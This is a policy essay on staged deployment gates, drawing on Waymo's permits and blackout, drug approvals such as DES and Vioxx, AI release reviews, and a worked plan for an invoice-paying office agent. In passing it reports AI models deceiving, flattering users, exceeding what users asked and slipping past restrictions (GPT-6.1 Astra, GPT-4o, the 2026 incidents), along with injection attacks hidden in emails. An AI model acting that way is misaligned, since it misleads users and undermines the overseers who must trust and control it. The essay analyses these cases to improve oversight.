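California divides its approval between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides where driverless cars may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the service that carries paying passengers. On November 21, 2025, the department approved a larger area for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento, along with a new vehicle, the Ojai. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), dated January 28, Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the expansion. Anyone could protest within 20 days. For an earlier expansion in 2025, the commission's approval came 45 days after the department's.

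The two reviews cover different risks. The passenger plan explains, for example, how a rider can call for urgent help and how staff can send another car if a trip is interrupted. An office agent could also need separate reviews, with one authority checking how it handles personal data and another checking how it makes payments.

The department's approval covers every type of road, including freeways, at all speed limits and hours, in any rain or fog. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. Within those limits, Waymo can change where and when its cars drive, and says it validates each new area before driverless operation begins. The state sets the outer boundary and leaves most of the staging to the company. But a year after approving the larger area, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the freeways in it.

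### Conditional approval of medicines

Medicines regulators sometimes approve a drug before its benefit is certain and require the company to finish the research afterwards. In the United States, a drug for a serious disease can receive *accelerated approval* if it improves a measure likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour size. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients do better.

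These trials often run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992. The required trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date, in one case by almost 12 years. The drug Makena, approved in 2011 to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 but stayed on the market until 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval.

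In the European Union, a conditional approval for a medicine lasts one year unless regulators renew it. Of the 30 granted from 2006 to 2016, 11 had become standard approvals by the end of that period, after four years on average. Regulators had not suspended or revoked any. An expiry date requires someone to review the evidence every year, but it puts little pressure on a company that expects renewal.

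An agent developer could face the same temptation. If it opens a stage on the condition that it later checks a sample of payments against bank records, it has little reason to hurry the check once customers are paying. The permission should lapse if the check isn't finished by the agreed date, and the developer should start the check before opening the stage.

### Reviews before an AI model's release

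OpenAI moves a model from research to staff use to public release, and requires a safety review before each move, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It then tests whether the model evades restrictions and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor before staff use it in real work, where it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and re-examines the alerts that arose during staff use. Staff use can reveal problems that tests miss, as it did with the model for very long tasks whose internal use OpenAI paused.

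The reviews have also stopped a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October.

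Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it judged to have reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. That rating required stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company therefore responded to a dangerous ability by adding protection, but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of untrustworthy behaviour. OpenAI has not published a threshold for deception or for acting beyond instructions, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

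Developers hold most of the authority over these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

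Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, but said such decisions should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to give outside assessors access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It can't veto their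 reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Assessors with this access can tell the public that a review was poor, but the companies still decide whether to release.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals before Congress, none of them law, that would each let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on release by requiring developers of advanced models to get approval first. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. As with medicines, a single approval before release would not control how fast an agent then spreads. To limit that speed, regulators would need separate checkpoints for expanding the agent's permissions and its number of users.

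### A gate that measured the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained the failure the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In training the update, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited flattery. The standard test results looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

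This canary release failed because people often like flattery, so the measure of success improved as the model became more flattering. Testing it on a hundred times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The company has since said that it will treat flattery as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the statistics look good.

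The office-agent company could make the same mistake if it widened deployment based on customer satisfaction. Customers may be happy with an agent that pays every invoice without question until it pays a forged one. The company should base the decision on payments checked against bank records, and let a reviewer with a specific concern delay it until someone has investigated.

### What waiting costs

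Strict gates can also lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Kalra and Groves, compared two policies for driverless cars. One allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other kept them off the road until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Cars that are slightly safer than people prevent some deaths immediately, and experience on the road can help developers improve the cars.

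The result depends on early crashes not setting the technology back. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year and driverless cars take over a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, or 2,000 over five years. Cars that are 75% safer would save 3,000 a year. If a public backlash against the first cars delayed the better ones by more than eight months, the early release would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Cruise's collapse after one badly handled crash suggests such a setback is possible, though Waymo went on growing.

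Regulators also can't easily tell that a car is 10% safer than a human driver. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator that tried to release cars once they were 10% safer could release some that were worse than human drivers. This is an argument for starting small, which gives some people the benefit early and produces the missing evidence.

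Economists have made similar estimates for medicines. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years. That comparison leaves out harms from drugs that stayed on the market. Also in 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency's staff disputed their data.

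The right standard for widening depends on what people lose by waiting. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what risk of approving an ineffective drug would minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual limit is 2.5%. They got 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had few treatments, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

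The same reasoning applies to the office agent. In the earlier example, paying bills by hand cost about $1 per payment and each misdirected payment cost $1,500, so customers would gain from the agent as long as it made fewer than 6.7 more errors per 10,000 payments than the clerks. A limit of two errors in 10,000 is much stricter. The company can still defend it, because suppliers bear part of the loss without sharing the savings, and because the average leaves out rare, very large losses. But if the delay grows to months, the company should recalculate whether the strict limit is worth its cost.

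### A four-stage plan

The office-agent company could introduce automatic payments in Canada by letting the agent pay only suppliers that the customer has paid before, up to $500 at a time. A higher limit would need its own stage.

| Stage | What changes | Payments | Widen at | Unclear | Restrict at | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent prepares payments and a clerk approves each one | 3,000 | 0 errors | 1 | 2 or more | Head of engineering |
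| 2 | The agent pays without approval | 15,000 | 2 or fewer | 3 or 4 | 5 or more | Safety lead, independent of sales |
| 3 | More customers join | 100,000 | 12 or fewer | 13 to 15 | 16 or more | Panel that includes a customer and a bank |
| 4 | Any Canadian office can join | 500,000 | 60 or fewer | 61 or 62 | 63 or more | Company's board, after an outside assessor reports |

In stage 1, wrong payments count as errors even if the clerk catches them. In every stage, staff check payments against invoices and bank records, and count several errors with the same cause as one. After the last payment, they wait three weeks for late complaints before deciding whether to widen. A sequential test runs throughout. A leaked file, or a payment made on instructions hidden in an email, stops the stage immediately, regardless of the error count.

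The standard rises as more people are exposed. Passing stage 1 rules out an error rate of 10 or more per 10,000 payments, and that threshold falls to 5 after stage 2, 2 after stage 3 and 1.5 after stage 4. The company can use these rates to calculate how much money to set aside for the next stage. Suppose all 3,000 payments in stage 1 are clean. Stage 2 is five times as large, so it could bring up to 15 errors, or $7,500 at the $500 limit. If the agent only just passes each stage, the company would need about $21,000 for stage 3 and $49,000 for stage 4.

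Unclear results will be common. An agent exactly as accurate as the clerks has only about a 44% chance of passing all four stages at the first attempt. The company should decide beforehand what to do after an unclear result, or managers eager to expand will be tempted to treat it as a pass.

After an unclear result, the company admits no new customers and extends the stage once. For example, if stage 3 produces 14 errors, the agent makes another 50,000 payments for the existing customers, and the company widens the deployment only if the total number of errors is 20 or fewer. With this extension, an agent as accurate as the clerks passes stage 3 about 92% of the time instead of 79%. An agent with twice the clerks' error rate passes 5% of the time instead of 4%.

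If the result is still unclear, existing customers keep automatic payments for three months while engineers look for the cause of the errors. After that, the agent returns to preparing payments for a clerk to approve, unless the panel renews the permission and publishes its reasons.

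## Harms that a staged rollout can miss

The office agent could pass all four stages of its plan and still be dangerous. At each stage, the company counts payment errors found within about three weeks, among customers who rarely deal with other agents. Some harms take years to appear, and some look like ordinary bad luck. Others begin only when agents are common, or when criminals decide that an attack is worth the effort.

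### Harm that appears years later

American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix in the daughters of women who had taken it. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed this cancer, roughly 40 times the usual risk, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*. The discovery was partly luck, because a cluster of patients aged 15 to 22 happened to be diagnosed at the same hospital (Zamora-León, 2021, *Are the Effects of DES Over?*).

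If doctors had begun cautiously by giving diethylstilbestrol to 5,000 pregnant women and watching the mothers and babies for a year, they would have found no cancers. About twenty years later, two or three of the roughly 2,500 daughters would have developed cancer. Following this fairly small group for long enough would have revealed the danger, but enrolling more women would not have revealed it any sooner. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 4,822 exposed daughters that found four cases, when 0.15 would normally be expected.

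Following people for decades requires a record of who took the drug. The National Cancer Institute warns that it may now be impossible for most people to confirm exposure to DES. White and colleagues therefore used cancer registries to compare women by year of birth. Among women born in the DES years, they counted 112 of these cancers at ages 60 to 64, against 62 expected. Most of those women were never exposed, which dilutes any effect, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.03 to 3.41.

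Similarly, an office agent could enter a wrong tax code that nobody notices until an audit three years later. If the company updates the agent every month, it will have released 36 more versions by then. The company should mark each record with the version that wrote it, and recheck a random sample of old work after one year and after three. These checks would come too late to prevent the first errors, but the company could use them to find out whom to warn.

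Doctors also had a reason to stop prescribing DES long before anyone knew about the cancers. Research presented in 1953 showed that it did not prevent miscarriages, and a drug with no benefit is not worth any unknown risk. Similarly, if the company can't show that one of an agent's permissions helps customers, it should withdraw that permission without waiting for evidence of harm.

### Harm hidden among common events

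Even when someone looks for them, extra heart attacks are harder to spot than cases of a very rare cancer, because many older patients have heart attacks anyway. More than 80 million people took the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, between its launch in 1999 and its withdrawal in September 2004.

The trial that led to the withdrawal gave 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps either Vioxx or a placebo. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported that 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year, so Vioxx injured about seven in every 1,000 users each year. That is a larger share than that of DES daughters who ever developed the rare cancer, but no doctor could tell which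 heart attacks Vioxx had caused.

*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) used Californian health records to measure the background rate of heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Patients who had taken Vioxx or similar painkillers had 8,143 of these events in 2.3 million patient-years, or about 3.5 per 1,000 patients a year. The odds of such an event were 1.59 times as high on Vioxx as on celecoxib, its closest competitor, and 3.58 times as high on high doses of Vioxx.

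On those figures, a small first stage would probably have missed the added risk. If 3,000 such patients had taken Vioxx for six months, they would have had about 5.3 of these events at the background rate and 8.4 if the drug raised the risk by 59%. With a 5% limit on false alarms, analysts would have needed ten events to conclude that the risk had risen, and the chance of reaching ten at the higher rate was only about one in three.

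An earlier trial had given a warning. It compared Vioxx with naproxen, another painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* reports that eighteen patients on Vioxx and four on naproxen had non-fatal heart attacks. The Food and Drug Administration received the results in June 2000, but the difference was at first attributed to naproxen protecting the heart, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule that out. The Californian study later found no sign that naproxen protects the heart.

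Regulators could probably have settled the question sooner with health records. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, searched British records for patients who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure after a Vioxx prescription. They compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's earlier use. This method would have revealed the danger two years after launch, more than three years before the withdrawal. That estimate may be optimistic, because the researchers knew which harm to look for. Use of a new drug also tends to rise over time, which can make a harmless drug look dangerous in this kind of comparison. Over the whole period, this method put the increase in risk at 83%, while a comparison between different patients put it at 18%.

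For the office agent, the equivalent of a heart attack might be a bill paid late. If offices already pay 5% of their bills late and the agent raises that to 6%, few customers will complain, so checking complaints won't reveal the rise. The company could instead assign bills at random to the agent or to a clerk. It would need about 6,400 bills in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Comparing the agent with its own previous version would repeat the naproxen problem, because either version could have caused a difference in the rate.

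### Why a 1% rollout can't show what happens at 60%

Suppose 1% of offices, chosen at random, use an agent. When two offices do business, the chance that both use one is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If 60% of offices use agents, the chance is 36%, so a 60-fold increase in use leads to a 3,600-fold increase in encounters between agents.

In a million dealings between offices, the 1% rollout would include about 100 encounters between agents. If one encounter in 1,000 caused harm, the company should expect 0.1 harms and would probably see none. With a 60% rollout, it should expect 360 harms in the same number of dealings.

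*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when everyone who shares a resource has an agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers each needed a correction approved before a software release. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The paper compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team of agents, one for each person, that could exchange messages. The table gives the results for two models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The clinic figures are for cases in which information about a patient arrived over several calls.

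| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The fourth setting was a group order or booking in which one person had made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In at least 94% of team cases, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases.

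The number of agents mattered too. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The larger teams faced different scenarios, which may explain part of the drop.

Some of the gaps closed once the researchers understood the cause. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking and following up raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95% across all cases, above the single agent's 84%. For group orders, the best simple fix was to block checkout until the agent had read its messages. The shared platform's operator would have to add that check, and may see no reason to while agents are rare.

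Paliskara and colleagues show that agents that work well alone can interfere with each other. But they compared teams of agents with a single agent, not with people acting for themselves, and they did not vary the share of people who used agents. Their results therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if 60% of people used agents.

A developer can also put many agents in one customer's office by replacing a single agent with a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both goals. Some runs used a single agent, and others used a team of a manager and eight programmers, all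 copies of the same model.

The teams' software caught fewer cases. The drop was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 and 35 points for two others, and about 5 and 1 points for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, 3 points, while the other four models dropped 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone or from how a team did on another task.

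The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the dangers they found. Statistically, those differences accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The office-agent company should treat a move from one agent to a team as a new stage, even if customers, tasks and permissions stay the same.

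To learn how agents from different offices interact, the company could offer the agent to every business in one small trading network, such as a fishing port and its suppliers, while keeping total use low. Choosing businesses by location helps because neighbouring firms trade with each other. The test would miss effects that appear only at national scale, such as thousands of agents competing for the same delivery slots.

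### Many copies failing on the same day

Suppose 1,000 customers each lose the agent's help on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one customer is affected on an average day, and the chance of ten or more being affected on the same day is about one in nine million. If all the failures have one cause, the average rate is the same, but all 1,000 customers lose the agent's help together, on average once every 1,000 days. A 90-day stage has a 91% chance of missing that failure. Even if it happened during a stage with only ten customers, their clerks could probably cope, so the stage might not reveal the harm of a failure affecting all 1,000.

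Copies of one model are likely to fail together because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running one of the models completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each agent received a different number. The share of agents choosing the most popular option was almost the same in both cases, so a test of individual agents would have found little difference.

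On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. A car normally proceeds once it receives their advice, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and cars waited in the road.

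The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That may be the number of stoppages rather than cars, since press reports put the fleet in the hundreds. People had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. But such a precaution can fail as a fleet grows, even if each car behaves exactly as before. As an invented example, suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, and in a blackout every moving car needs an answer after five minutes of driving. The workers can handle 40 requests a minute, and a fleet of 100 cars makes at most 20. With 1,000 cars, requests soon exceed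 40 a minute, and the queue grows until about 800 cars are waiting, for 20 minutes each.

A company could find this limit by calculation, or in a simulation that includes the remote staff as well as the cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't make the calculation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests that such jams may be hard to clear if the company manages each car separately instead of as part of a system. He calls for emergency planning with local officials that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and heavy public dependence on the cars.

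The office-agent company has a similar problem because it relies on clerks to review doubtful payments. If a bank redesigns its website and every agent asks for help on the same morning, the clerks may approve payments without reading them. Before each expansion, the company should rehearse such a surge at the scale it plans to reach.

### Attackers who wait

The rule of three assumes that the rate of harm stays the same as use grows, but criminals can choose to wait until an agent is widely used, when they have more to gain. Suppose it costs $50,000 to develop a forged invoice that deceives the agent at 5% of offices and takes $1,000 from each of them. If 40 offices used the agent, the fraud would bring in $2,000, far less than it cost to develop. If 10,000 offices used it, the fraud would bring in $500,000. The early stages can therefore be free of fraud even though the agent had the same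 weakness then.

Someone who discovers the weakness early also has a reason to keep quiet. Using it now would earn $2,000 and alert the company, while waiting would earn $50,000 on average, even with a 90% chance that the company fixed it first.

Attackers can also combine products. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research in which adversaries used individually safe models together to complete harmful tasks that neither could reliably complete alone. Each developer could monitor its own rollout closely and see nothing alarming.

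The company could hire people to attack the agent and reward them as if it already had 10,000 customers. In this example, a reward above $50,000 would make reporting the flaw more profitable than saving it for later, at least for someone willing to deal with the company. Paid attackers will miss some weaknesses, so the company also needs spending limits that still work when an attack succeeds. It should expect fraud per payment to rise as the agent spreads. Forecasts from extreme-value theory don't solve this problem, because attackers change their requests.

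### When even one event is too many

A staged rollout depends on developers seeing small harms before larger ones occur. If an agent could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, even the first such event would be intolerable, so the developer could not safely use a staged rollout to learn how often these events happen.

Limiting the size of each stage is not enough. By the earlier formulas, the expected number of harms in the next stage after a clean record could be as high as 3*k*, where *k* is the size of that stage divided by the size of all earlier use. To keep that number below 1 in 10,000, *k* must be below 1 in 30,000. After three million clean tasks, the developer could therefore allow fewer than 100 more in the next stage. The agent would never reach ordinary use at that rate, so the developer needs some other kind of evidence.

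Because a staged rollout can miss some harms, there is a case for capability tests and safety cases before any stage begins. Testers first try to find out whether the model can do something dangerous with its safeguards removed and with expert help. If it can't, the safety case can rest on that inability. If it can, the developer has to show that the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker or a model trying to evade them. Both arguments have gaps, because testers may miss an ability that someone else later finds, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that people are observing it.

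Defenders of staging reply that catastrophes usually have warning signs, which limited use can reveal. An agent that could cause a disaster by escaping its restrictions would probably slip past them in minor ways first. OpenAI's agents did so in 2026, in the Medicare breach and in the incident that led the company to pause training that September.

The absence of precursors is a weaker reason to continue a rollout than their presence is to stop it. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails in one attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if a single stolen password disables all three once in 10,000 attempts, the risk is about a hundred times higher. The developer could measure each safeguard's failure rate accurately in a small stage and still miss the shared weakness. The developer should therefore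 make the safety case before deployment, and can then use a limited rollout to test its assumptions. If a precursor occurs that the safety case ruled out, the developer should halt the rollout.

Some of these risks arise before the first public stage. In both OpenAI incidents, the agents belonged to systems the company was still training or testing. Paliskara and colleagues cite two more cases involving OpenAI's agents: one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. Developers should therefore require a safety case before any training or internal use that could cause serious harm, and treat staff access as a stage with its own limits.

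### Pressure to widen

A company that notices a warning may have strong financial reasons to explain it away. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* describes a study that concluded Vioxx's risks would have been apparent in 2001 if Merck's unpublished trials had been public. The researchers obtained the data only because of lawsuits against Merck, which rejected their analysis.

In 2008 Joseph Ross, the lead author of that study, and colleagues had already used documents from the lawsuits to accuse Merck of playing down safety results. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a polemical article about ghostwriting in medicine, says that the published report of one Vioxx trial left out some participants' deaths. The report's first author said Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and written the first draft. This evidence comes largely from critics and litigation, but it shows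 why outsiders should see all of a company's results, including those from stages that ended badly.

AI developers face similar pressure. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users despite its own testers' doubts, but it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so developers sometimes resist the pressure. Competition makes this harder, because a company that pauses may lose customers to one that does not. Regulators can reduce that risk by applying the same checkpoints to every developer.

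Others argue that early, wide use is a safety measure. Sam Altman has argued that gradual releases give society time to adjust, and some evidence supports him. Booking platforms are unlikely to make agents read the platforms' messages before checkout until enough agents use them to cause trouble. Waymo changed its software and emergency procedures after the blackout, when a large fleet failed and exposed a limit that smaller outages had not.

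That argument is strongest for harms that people can notice and reverse. It does not apply to a catastrophe, or to a harm like that of DES, which nobody could see while use was spreading. It also supports gradual expansion more than fast expansion, since banks and city officials can't adjust in a few weeks to an agent spreading from 1% of offices to 60%. A developer could give them some of the time they need by telling them the planned size and date of each expansion and lending them test copies of the agent months beforehand.
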